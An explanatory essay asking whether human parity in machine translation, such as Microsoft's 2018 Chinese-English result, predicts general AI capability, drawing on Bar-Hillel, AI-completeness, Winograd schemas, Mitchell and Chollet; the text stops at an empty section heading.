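# Does human parity on one task, such as translation, predict general AI capability?

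## What a claim of human parity says and what people infer from it

Human parity is the finding that a machine's output on a task is no worse than that of a stated group of people, under a stated test. Researchers have reported human-level or better results in the board game Go, in sorting photographs into categories and in transcribing conversation. In March 2018, Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system's English translations of Chinese news were on a par with those of professional translators.

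People tend to take human parity on one task as a sign of how close machines are to general capability, meaning competence across most kinds of intellectual work, including work that nobody built or trained the machine to do. Translation is a good test of that inference because the 2018 system could only translate Chinese sentences into English. It could not summarise the article it had just translated or answer a question about it.

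### How machines came to translate

Machine translation uses software to translate text or speech from one language into another. The earliest systems used grammar rules that researchers wrote by hand. In the 1990s, IBM researchers used statistics instead, estimating from large collections of translated text which words in two languages tend to match. By 2009, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, statistical models had largely overtaken rules on many language tasks. Neural machine translation, the leading method from about 2016, uses a neural network for the whole task. The network learns from sentences paired with their translations, and larger systems use tens of millions of these pairs.

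Large language models (LLMs) have since become the main approach to machine translation. They learn to predict text in general, and translation is one of many things they can do. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that most entrants in the 2025 contest at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, used LLMs, and that the best system overall was Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most of the field's history, translation systems could only translate, so arguments from that period do not automatically apply to LLMs.

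### Narrow and general systems

A narrow system does one kind of thing. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a rough test for this. If the context or specification changes even a little, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it does well again. Microsoft's translator was narrow by this standard, because people would have had to retrain it on French to get French translations.

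A narrow AI system can be extremely good at its task. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes a scheme in which Morris and colleagues grade AI systems separately on performance and generality. They class AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" because its skill is at the 99th percentile but limited to Go. A parity claim places a system on the performance scale, but placing it on the generality scale requires other evidence.

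Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general capability at about human level or above, though definitions vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which means breadth as well as depth. "General-purpose AI" is a weaker term, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies to models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. Today's LLMs clearly qualify as general-purpose AI, whether or not one calls any of them AGI.

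### What a parity claim leaves open

The claim that a system is "as good as a human" is incomplete unless it is clear which humans it was compared with, on what material, who judged the comparison and by what measure. These choices can determine the result.

The meaning of "human parity" depends on which humans the machine is compared with. IBM's Deep Blue played chess against Garry Kasparov, and IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* against two of its great champions, but tests of reading have not used such elite opponents. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the human scores in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks, six of which machines had done better on than people. For one reading task, the "human" score came from 2,257 online workers earning an average of $3.60 an hour, and the paper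 suggests that this pay may partly explain the size of the machines' lead.

Calling the translators in a parity claim "professional" is not much more precise than calling them "human". In *What Does It Mean for Artificial Intelligence to Achieve Parity*, a commentary on the Microsoft result from the research organisation MITRE, Jennifer DeCamp pointed out that anyone in the United States and many other countries can declare themselves a professional translator. Microsoft had not screened its translators for certificates, training or years of experience. She added that professional translators nearly always work in teams with editors, terminology managers and subject experts, most of whom use software that already includes machine translation. Comparing a system with a translator who works alone without this software is convenient, but it doesn't test the system against the service clients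 usually pay for.

The test material matters as much. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task of yes-or-no questions, people answered a sample of 100 questions, about 3% of the test, while the machines answered all of it. Differences between kinds of text are even larger in translation. Hassan and colleagues noted that quality varies a great deal across languages, subjects and genres, roughly in line with the amount of training data, and they did not claim that their result would hold outside Chinese-to-English news.

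A claim of parity in translation also depends on human raters, because translation has no answer key. Two good translators will render the same sentence differently, and both can be correct. A rater who misses a mistranslation will score it as a success. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) re-examined the 2018 comparison and found that the verdict depended on who the raters were, how much of the surrounding text they saw and how the human translations had been produced.

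Even with an answer key, the scoring method can bias the comparison between humans and machines. In the first version of SQuAD, a test in which the reader picks out the phrase in a passage that answers a question, the researchers treated one worker's answer as the human attempt and other workers' answers as correct. A worker who chose a defensible but different phrase could therefore lose the point. The best machines led by 8.3 percentage points on exact matches, but some unknown part of that lead reflects disagreement among people about where a phrase begins and ends. Another weakness is that parity in the 2018 sense means the test found no statistically significant difference between machine and human scores, and a less sensitive test is more likely to find none.

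The field still has these problems. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text together. Only 49 gave any human baseline, and just one of those mentioned a time limit for the people taking the test. Without that information, baselines are hard to interpret, because scores from people given ten seconds per picture are hardly comparable to scores from people given ten minutes.

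Even when a paper specifies these things, the details tend to be left out as the news spreads. The 2018 paper was careful about its limits. Microsoft's blog post, *Neural Machine Translation reaches historic milestone* (2018), announced a system that could translate "with the same accuracy as a human from Chinese to English". The post named the test set further down, but a reader who stopped at the opening sentence would think the claim was about the Chinese language, when the evidence concerned some news stories.

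### Three inferences from one result

Even when a parity claim is sound and fully specified, people still draw several conclusions from results on a single task, often together: that a system at parity is already general, that general systems will follow soon, and, where machines still fail at the task, that general systems must be far off. These are separate claims, and the evidence for one can be good even if the evidence for another is worthless.

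A likelihood ratio is a way to check them. It is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Fever is a usual symptom of malaria, but on a ward full of influenza patients it tells a doctor little, because most of the patients without malaria have a fever too. The part that people neglect is the second one, how often the observation would turn up anyway. Where it would turn up about as often either way, the ratio is close to one and nobody should change their mind. (The ratio governs how far to move from an earlier opinion. Whether that opinion was sensible to begin with is another matter.)

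Parity in translation is weak evidence that a system is already general. We would expect a general system to translate well, but even that is not certain. Most well-educated adults cannot translate Chinese news to a professional standard, and the US government guidelines that DeCamp cites hold that competence in two languages is necessary for translation but not sufficient. A machine could therefore match a well-educated adult at every task and still fall short of parity with professionals. The larger problem is that a system that is not general can also reach parity, as the 2018 system did, given enough sentence pairs and a favourable choice of test. There is also seldom any need to infer generality from a translation score, since one can simply try the system on other work. This applies to LLMs too. We know that Gemini 2.5 Pro is a broad system because people use it for many things, and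 its win at WMT adds little to that knowledge.

The expectation that general systems will follow soon is harder to dismiss, and it is also the conclusion that tempts people most. It is about when the field as a whole will get there, so a narrow system could in principle be evidence for it. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) observes that people who see a machine do something amazing in a narrow area often assume the field is that much further along towards general AI. Deep Blue was hailed as the first step of a revolution, IBM called Watson "a first step into cognitive systems", and the language model GPT-3 was described as a step towards general intelligence. In translation, PC Gamer's *Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence* quotes Marco Trombetti, head of the translation company Translated, as saying that "we are approaching singularity in AI". With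 hindsight, GPT-3 did belong to the line of work that produced today's general-purpose systems, and Deep Blue did not. Observers used much the same words for both, which suggests that an impressive feat by itself did not help them tell the two apart.

Someone trying to predict AI progress in 2018 could have learned more from how Hassan and colleagues' system worked than from the claim that it matched human translators. The system was based on the Transformer, the network design underneath nearly all current LLMs, which came out of research on machine translation. *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI* (2026) even calls translation the "central laboratory" in which AI researchers tested attention (the mechanism by which a network learns which parts of the input to focus on) and other ideas that later proved general. Progress in translation was therefore connected to progress in AI at large,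 but because they shared methods, not because a system reached human parity. The Transformer already existed when Hassan and colleagues chose it, and it would have been just as useful elsewhere had their translations come out slightly below the human ones.

Failure on one task can be strong evidence that a particular system is not general, provided that a general system would almost certainly have succeeded. It is much weaker evidence about when general AI will arrive. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Czech has different words for male and female nurses, and the record makes it clear that these nurses are men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used the word for female nurses, a mistake a competent human translator would not make. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol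 were among the most general systems built by then, so a system can make this mistake and still have broad capabilities. The mistake does not by itself show that machines understand nothing or have a very long way to go.

It also matters how the sentence came to light. Contributors to the benchmark went looking for inputs that break leading models, and the collection now holds 3,456 of them across 109 languages. Zouhar and colleagues are explicit that it is not meant to estimate the quality an ordinary user would get. A search of this kind will turn up failures whether general systems are two years away or fifty, so the bare existence of failures barely moves the ratio. (How quickly new models learn to pass would be more informative.)

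*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a study of how to adjudicate claims about AGI, notes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party making the claim chooses the set. Arul Menezes, who helped lead Microsoft's translation project, said the team had picked a "best-case situation" for data and resources. Testing a favorable case is a reasonable way to find out whether parity is possible, but it also makes parity more likely for a system with no general capability. The result is therefore weaker evidence about whether such capability is present or near.

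How much evidence of general capability remains after these qualifications depends on how one thinks abilities are related, and there are three main views. The first is that translation is AI-complete, meaning that only a system able to solve every other problem in AI could do it fully, so true parity would come close to proving generality. The second, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) attributes to the AI researcher François Chollet, is that a score shows only skill at the task, because enough training data can produce that skill without any general ability to reason. The third draws on the psychology of mental testing, in which a general factor is a single statistical dimension behind much of the variation in scores across many tests. On this view, a gain in translation is at least some evidence of gains elsewhere.

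## The view that translation requires general intelligence

The argument that translation is AI-complete is older than the term. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at MIT in May 1951. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) judged that highly accurate, fully automatic translation would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or some combination of the two. Either way, the machine would have to be much closer to a human in versatility than any he expected in the near future.

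In 1953 this was an informed opinion. He published an argument for it in 1960, in an appendix to a survey of the field.

### The box in the pen

The appendix, Bar-Hillel's *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), argues from the sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called John finally finds his toy box. A pen can be a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Other languages generally have separate words for these, so a translator has to choose. Anyone who knows English well picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

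Grammar doesn't show which meaning of "pen" is intended, because both are nouns and both fit the sentence. Many researchers expected the surrounding words to settle such cases. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, reasoned that the meaning of an ambiguous word must become clear if one looks at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers because they use knowledge that is not in the text, in this case a rough idea of sizes. They know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen but small enough to fit inside a playpen.

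He used another pair of sentences to show why counting neighbouring words would fail. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words. A program that relies on which words occur together would translate "pen" as the French *plume*, a writing pen, both times, and would be wrong the second time. Macklovitch (1995) points out that even a list of sizes would not be enough. The reader also has to work out from the sizes what follows when one object is inside another.

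His colleagues usually responded that someone should give the machine the knowledge it lacked. He thought this amounted to demanding "a universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical" because there is no limit to the number of facts people know. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them rather than storing them all. He allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but said there was no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as an intelligent person.

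That last step is too weak to support his conclusion. The lack of a proposal in 1960 is a good reason to expect no working system soon, but it is weak evidence that no imaginable program could work. The infinite number of facts is also less of an obstacle than it sounds, since one rule for comparing numbers covers all the facts about the chairs. The harder problem is picking out the relevant facts. A reader knows thousands of things about boxes and pens, yet somehow thinks only of their sizes.

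The argument was nonetheless influential. Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated it for a general audience in *The Future of Machine Translation*, using the phrase "slow neutrons and protons" as an example. Only someone who knows physics can tell whether the protons are slow too. He now called complete automation "wholly utopian" and speculation about learning machines premature at best. Oettinger (1963), a leading researcher on automatic dictionaries at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of the critique.

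### The term and its formal definitions

The term "AI-complete" came later. The online forum LessWrong credits the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining it in the 1980s, and Erik Mueller's 1987 thesis is an early example of its use. The *AI-complete* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, applies the term to any problem whose solution requires human-level machine intelligence, and adds that such a problem is "in other words, just too hard". One of its examples is building a machine with a human command of everyday language.

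The entry also supports this view by arguing that such problems may look self-contained, but every attempt to solve them had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need. The 1991 edition dates that observation to 1991, and the 2003 edition has almost the same text with the year changed. Because the argument rests on past failures, it holds only as long as attempts keep failing.

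The term "AI-complete" suggests a firmer claim because it is modelled on "NP-complete", a mathematical term for a property that can be proved. NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. "Quickly" means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be quickly converted into it. Because of these conversions, called reductions, a fast method for any one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. If translation were related to the rest of AI in the same way, solving it would also solve every other problem in AI.

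Roman Yampolskiy, in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, tries to make the analogy exact. He imagines a "human oracle", a function that takes in a string of text and returns the answer that people would give. In one version the oracle has the abilities of all human minds put together, and in another it returns their average answer. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- The human oracle can solve it.
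- Some polynomial-time procedure converts any problem that the oracle can solve into this one.

He takes the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, as his first AI-complete problem, because any other problem can be put to the machine as a question during the test. He then argues that answering questions in general is AI-complete, and that understanding speech is too, since ordinary software can read a question aloud. Chess does not qualify because the starting position on a board can hold only a limited amount of information, too little to encode an arbitrary question. He lists machine translation only as a strong candidate, without a proof.

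One objection to the step involving the Turing test is that a machine passes by responding as a person would, and most people respond to a hard chemistry question by saying they don't know. Passing therefore requires much less than the combined abilities of all human minds. The reduction works only if the examiner insists on correct answers, but then the test no longer measures whether a machine can pass for a person.

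*Towards a theory of AI completeness* (Shahaf and Amir, 2007) offers a different formal model, which suits translation better. It extends the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so that parts of a problem can be passed to a human. The work needed to solve a problem is then a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H measures the human's share and Φ_M the machine's. The human in the model can be an idealised one who answers at once, or a more realistic one who takes time, is right only with some probability, or tries harder when paid.

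With this model, one can ask how much human work a translation still needs, instead of whether a machine can translate. Bar-Hillel's *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), the survey that includes his famous appendix, recommends a partnership between a machine and a human "post-editor", with the human doing less as the programs improve. Time to Edit, the seconds per word that a professional needs to check and correct a translation, is a practical measure of a quantity close to Φ_H. In these terms, the AI-complete view is that Φ_H cannot reach zero until machines can do everything else too.

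### Hiding a question in a translation

A proof that translation is AI-complete would need a reduction, which here means a way to turn any question into a text to translate. The computer scientist Ernest Davis supplies the main part of one in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (2016).

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, where the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example begins with "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." In this sentence, "they" refers to the councilmen. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated," "they" refers to the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the reader relies on knowing why a council might refuse a permit.

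English uses "they" for any group of people, but French uses *ils* for men or mixed groups and *elles* for women, so a translator may have to work out who "they" refers to. Davis gives the example of Fred and George knocking on the door of Jane and Susan's apartment. If the sentence ends "but they did not answer", "they" refers to Jane and Susan, and the correct French pronoun is *elles*. If it ends "but they did not get an answer", "they" refers to Fred and George, and the correct pronoun is *ils*. A system that reliably gets both right has in effect worked out who was knocking and who was expected to answer.

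Translation was the original point of the councilmen example. In Terry Winograd's 1970 thesis, the people asking for a permit were women, and he explained that a French translator would have to choose between *ils* and *elles*. He later changed the women to demonstrators, which made the sentence clearer but removed its connection with translation.

Davis found that 33 of the 144 schemas then published could plausibly take this form. The device isn't limited to French pronouns, and works wherever the target language requires a distinction that the source language leaves out. In German, *ihre Mutter* can mean "her mother" or "their mother", so a translator into English has to choose. If Marie finds five abandoned kittens in the cellar and *ihre Mutter* was dead, the phrase means the kittens' mother. If *ihre Mutter* was displeased, it means Marie's. When people translated a collection of Winograd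 schemas into French and Portuguese, they had to alter some of the sentences because the grammatical gender required in those languages would have given away the answer. The Portuguese translators dropped eight for which they could find no suitable version.

The hidden questions so far, about doors and kittens, are easy, but the same method works for questions of any difficulty. Consider this text: "The men bet that 91 is a prime number, and the women bet that it is not. Once the referee had checked, they collected their winnings." Since 91 is 7 times 13, the women won, and the French pronoun must be *elles*. One can replace the arithmetic with a medical diagnosis, a point of contract law or any other yes-or-no question. If the translator never makes a mistake, the gender of the pronoun gives the answer.

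Translations can reveal a longer answer one character at a time. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27 possible characters, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 32 possibilities. An answer of 100 characters therefore takes at most 500 translations. Each text to be translated includes the characters found so far and a bet about the next one. If several answers would be valid, the text can specify the first in alphabetical order. The number of translations grows in proportion to the length of the answer, which is within polynomial time.

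This meets Yampolskiy's second condition, at least for problems that can be stated and answered in writing. The first condition also holds if every question hidden in the texts is one that some human can answer. In this sense perfect translation is AI-complete, and the result does not depend on how the translator works internally.

### Perfect translation and human parity

The difficulty is that the reduction concerns a "perfect" translator, one that never fails on any text, including texts designed to be as hard as possible. No human translator meets that standard. If the number 91 were replaced with an unsolved problem in mathematics, even the best translator in the world would have to guess the pronoun or ask the client. Human parity, by contrast, is judged on average over a sample of texts, and the people in the comparison also make mistakes.

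Bar-Hillel was aware of this. According to the survey, his standard was an average qualified translator, who will sometimes go wrong where even a poor machine would not, and he was "comparing averages only". He also admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like the one about the pen occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But he held that as long as they occur sometimes, a machine's output needs a human editor before anyone can claim that it matches a qualified translator's.

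That does not follow if the comparison is between averages. Suppose that two of 400 sentences require knowledge the machine lacks, and that it guesses one right and one wrong. If a human translator makes four mistakes in the same 400 through haste or tiredness, the machine can make three other mistakes and still match the human's total. These figures are invented, but the argument needs figures of this kind, and he had none.

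Translation systems can also avoid the hidden question, and a sensible default can handle much ordinary text. In July 2016, Davis gave "The girls sang a song and they danced" to the translation services of Google, Microsoft and Yandex. All three used the masculine pronoun *ils* in French, although "they" referred to the girls. He could not construct an English sentence that made any of them produce a feminine plural pronoun in any language. Yet he thought defaulting to the masculine was reasonable without a better strategy, because the masculine form also covers mixed groups and is almost certainly more common. Spanish and Italian often allow the translator to leave the pronoun out. *FairTranslate* (2025), a set of test sentences for gender bias in English-to-French translation, also accepts inclusive forms such as *infirmier.ière* for "nurse", which cover both genders.

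Bar-Hillel worried about machine translations that were smooth, grammatical and wrong, because readers would have no warning and might act on them. This is a serious argument against using such a system unsupervised. It has less bearing on whether a system at parity must be intelligent, because parity is judged on average quality, and a rare mistake barely changes the average even if it is dangerous.

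Others who took up the demand for "high quality" did not make it more exact. Lehmann and Stachowitz (1971), in *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, brought together some twenty specialists for the US Air Force and concluded that there was apparently no absolute standard, and that quality had to be defined for particular users and purposes. With quality defined this way, they thought good machine translations were achievable in the near future, and they recommended funding the research. Their conclusion is compatible with the argument about the pen, because a chemist reading Russian papers may seldom or never meet a sentence of that kind.

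### The defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge

A defender of the AI-complete view can still make the more modest claim that ordinary texts may contain so many small puzzles about the world that no system could reach even the human average without broad common sense. The Winograd Schema Challenge came close to testing this directly, since it isolates the kind of choice a translator has to make between *ils* and *elles*.

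Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd schema challenge in 2010 as a better test of machine understanding than the Turing test. In his now standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is replaced with "small," it refers to the suitcase. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so guessing gives 50%, and so does any rule that ignores the word that changes, such as always picking the nearest noun. People score around 95%. The rules also exclude pairs that simple word-matching can solve, such as a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic," since pills cannot be pregnant.

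For some years the challenge looked very hard. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that the only competition, held in 2016, had six entrants and used 60 pronoun problems drawn from existing texts. The best system scored 58%. Davis joked that year that English might drive every other language out of existence before AI systems could handle these pronouns. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) puts the first better-than-chance score on the original schemas at 57.1%, in 2018. Scores then rose quickly. Kocijan's own team reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team reached 90.1% that November.

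The successful systems were language models. Their builders trained them on very large amounts of text and then, in most cases, on problems resembling the test, without writing down facts about trophies or city councils for them.

Part of the success came from weaknesses in the test. Other researchers found that 37 of the 273 sentences in the usual version could be solved through common word associations. When a tree falls through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, "it" is likely to be the roof, because people often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees. But these sentences cannot explain a score of 90%, because a system that got all 37 right and guessed at the rest would score about 57%. Kocijan and colleagues also cite work by Elazar and others, who attributed the high scores to lax scoring, remaining flaws in the sentences and leakage from the training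 text. When those researchers corrected for these problems, the models' scores fell significantly.

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving Winograd schemas is no substitute for the ability to reason with common sense, "let alone for intelligence". Their conclusion carries some weight because two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped build the challenge and had believed in it. They say they wrongly assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. A model might handle "large" and "small" correctly when deciding whether a pronoun refers to a trophy or a suitcase, but be unable to apply the same knowledge to packing a box. They also doubt that any test made up of many small instances of one simple task could measure common sense.

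In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, warned Davis that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said the same year that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did much of the work.

If a system can pick the right referent in English without broad common sense, it can also pick the right French pronoun without it, and the modest version of the AI-complete view loses its main support. The reduction still holds, because it allows any question. But the questions in a sample of news stories are much more like those about trophies than those about contract law.

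The survey may have been too pessimistic when it said that a language model's success with the trophy sentence was "not even guaranteed to be progress" towards common sense more generally, and described machine common sense as still largely unsolved. It was judging the models of 2022 and earlier, and language models have become far more capable since. Training on large amounts of text, the method that beat the challenge, is also the basis of today's general-purpose systems. In hindsight, the 2019 scores were an early sign of something important, although nobody could have known that from a 90% score alone. The survey's reasoning about what a pass proves about the system that passed still holds.

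### Where the knowledge came from

Bar-Hillel was right that translators need knowledge of the world. One example of the problem he described is a sentence about two nurses who share the men's world record, which three leading systems mistranslated into Czech. Choosing the right translation requires knowing how athletics works, in addition to the dictionary and the grammar. He was also right that the remaining errors would be the hardest to fix. He warned against being impressed when the possible versions of a Russian sentence fall from tens of thousands to 81 (four words with three possible translations each). The last fifth of the work would take many times the effort of the rest, and he expected a few per cent to remain out of reach for good.

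He wrongly assumed that a machine could get the knowledge only if people wrote the encyclopedia, which he reasonably thought they would never finish. But much of what people know leaves traces in what they write. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* (2012) made this point about the statistical translation systems of the time, which worked from pairs of matching sentences in two languages, without grammar rules or definitions of words. Grammarians and lexicographers get their information from texts, so the texts must contain it. Texts also contain information, though less complete, about the sizes of toy boxes. Few people write that a toy box is bigger than a fountain pen, but many write about lifting, tripping over or climbing into a toy box.

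In his 1960 survey, Bar-Hillel warned against overestimating what statistics could do for translation, and later history went against him. He made a better prediction in the survey's passage about the group at MIT, where he doubted that machines could consistently produce high-quality translations unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word". He seems to have regarded this as another reason for pessimism, but it turned out to be a fair description of what would work.

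His 1953 guess, that accurate automatic translation would need trillions of bits, learning, or some combination of the two, looks better still. Large language models are such a combination. Kocijan and colleagues mention models with a hundred billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, which had learned from half a trillion words. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, such a model takes up 1.6 trillion bits. He was wrong in 1960 to make the stronger claim that accurate automatic translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether".

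### The reply from large language models

People who still favour the AI-complete view can find some support in this history. The 2025 WMT results showed that the systems that now translate best also have broad abilities. Bar-Hillel said in 1953 that accurate translation would require something as versatile as a person, and arguably machines did become good translators by learning about nearly everything people write about. On this view, it was a mistake to think of translation as a narrow skill.

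The reply gives a plausible reason why general training should help with translation. A model trained on text about athletics, contract law and playpens has more information to use when a sentence is ambiguous.

But it does not justify inferring broad capability from good translation, and Microsoft's narrow 2018 system is hard to reconcile with that inference. A defender has to say that the test the system passed was too easy. That may well be true, but then the evidence for broad capability comes from passing a harder test, which the defender has to specify.

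It is also hard to tell how much of the LLMs' advantage comes from the breadth of their training and how much from their size. They generally have more parameters than the older translation systems, and their developers spent far more on training them. A fair comparison would train a translation-only system with the same computing power and a comparable amount of text, then test both on sentences that require knowledge of the world to translate correctly. If the translation-only system still did much worse, good translation of such sentences would be real evidence of broad knowledge. That would still fall short of evidence for general capability. Knowledge of how big a playpen is, and of many similar facts, is enough to translate the sentence about John's toy box, but running a laboratory or managing a building site takes considerably more.

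## The view that success on one task shows skill at that task only

Bar-Hillel thought that only a very versatile machine could translate well. He also coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that an early success begins a continuous path to the goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, one of AI's earliest critics, adopted the term. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* recounts that he had in mind people who picture the field as "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI, and who therefore count even a trivial advance in a program as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing.

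Dreyfus gathered many cases of small early successes that made researchers overconfident, as a reviewer of one of his books remarked in The New York Review of Books. Some of these researchers worked on translation.

The comparison with the monkey works because everybody already knows that climbing trees doesn't lead to the moon. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in March 1926, rose 41 feet. Monkeys have climbed higher, yet the rocket was an early step towards the moon. An observer who compared only heights would have thought the monkey more promising. To judge better, the observer would need to ask how each of them got up there and whether the same method would work further up.

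Dreyfus was right that performance on a task is by itself a poor measure of progress towards AI, but he tended to conclude that a particular success leads nowhere, which does not follow. In 2012 he saw no reason to believe that anyone was making progress towards AI. That autumn a neural network won the yearly ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin, and much of today's AI descends from the work that followed.

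### Hard for people, easy for machines

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies. The first is that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. The second is that a task's difficulty for people shows how hard it is for a machine, which Mitchell argues is often backwards. Walking down a crowded pavement takes us no thought because we evolved to do it. She lists Go, complex mathematics and translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that are very hard for people but have turned out relatively easier for machines.

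If success on one task shows skill at that task only, much of the awe at a parity claim in translation is misplaced. A professional translator of Chinese news has spent years learning two languages and a good deal about the world, and could probably also write a report or plan a trip. We are used to seeing these abilities together in people, so we expect to see them together in machines.

Mitchell's own list of tasks that are hard for machines has not lasted well, though. In 2021 it included carrying on a conversation, but by the end of 2022 AI was best known for conversation. How hard a task is for people is a bad guide to how hard it is for machines, but nobody has found a reliable replacement, so sceptics and enthusiasts should be equally cautious in their predictions.

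Another of the fallacies concerns names. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who called the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND", and advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in how tests are named. When machines beat the human scores on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, one news outlet announced in a headline that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The test only required picking a phrase out of a passage, which is a limited version of reading. Few people would have been tempted to base predictions on parity if the test had been given a neutral name.

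Mitchell has continued to hold this view as the models have improved. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she explains why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do, and how researchers could measure machine cognition better.

### Skill that developers can buy

Mitchell's fallacies explain why people infer general ability from skill at one task. The most developed argument that this inference is invalid for machines is in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), written when Chollet was at Google. Chollet argues that the inference works for people because nobody is born knowing how to play chess. Someone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, which would also have let them learn many other things. A machine may have acquired its skill another way, so the same score does not support the same conclusion.

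Developers can give a machine skill at a task by building in knowledge of it, as IBM's engineers did for Deep Blue, or by supplying more training data. Chollet shows how little the second method may require by imagining a lookup table that stores situations along with the right response to each. The table handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and copying its response. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game. Similarly, a large enough phrasebook could translate tourists' sentences, but we wouldn't call it intelligent.

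His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. It also played a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The scope is the range of tasks under discussion, and it has to be stated because no system is good at everything. (People find short routes between points on a map rather well, but do badly when asked for the longest route.) Efficiency depends on three further things. Priors are what the system knows before it starts. Experience is what it meets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs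 from what the system has already met. Without the formal apparatus, the idea is roughly a fraction, averaged over the tasks in the scope:

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two translation systems start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same quality in a new language, one after 20,000 sentence pairs and the other after 20 million. They would score the same on a parity test. On Chollet's definition, the first is far more intelligent because it reached that quality with a thousandth of the experience.

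The definition also changes what a test should measure. Chollet calls the finished network that plays a game or translates a sentence a "skill program", and the intelligent system, if there is one, is the process that produced it. He likens a program that an engineer writes for one task to the ink and paper of a mathematical proof, where the intelligence belongs to whoever found the proof. By this reasoning, a parity test on a finished translation program tests the wrong thing. He concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

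That conclusion depends on accepting Chollet's definition of intelligence, which he says he does not offer as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning, though it grants that such efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The difference matters a lot for general capability, because a model that has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime scores badly on efficiency but may still be able to draft contracts, find bugs and translate. Efficiency becomes important when the work is new and there is little to learn from. General capability includes such work, so Chollet's objection still applies, but more narrowly than his definition suggests.

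He was also describing the systems of 2019. He thought the evidence showed that deep-learning models were much like his lookup table, able to handle only cases close to their training data. He allowed that later methods might generalise more strongly, but insisted on measuring this directly, and introduced a set of puzzles, ARC, in the same paper to do so.

### Hofstadter's three positions

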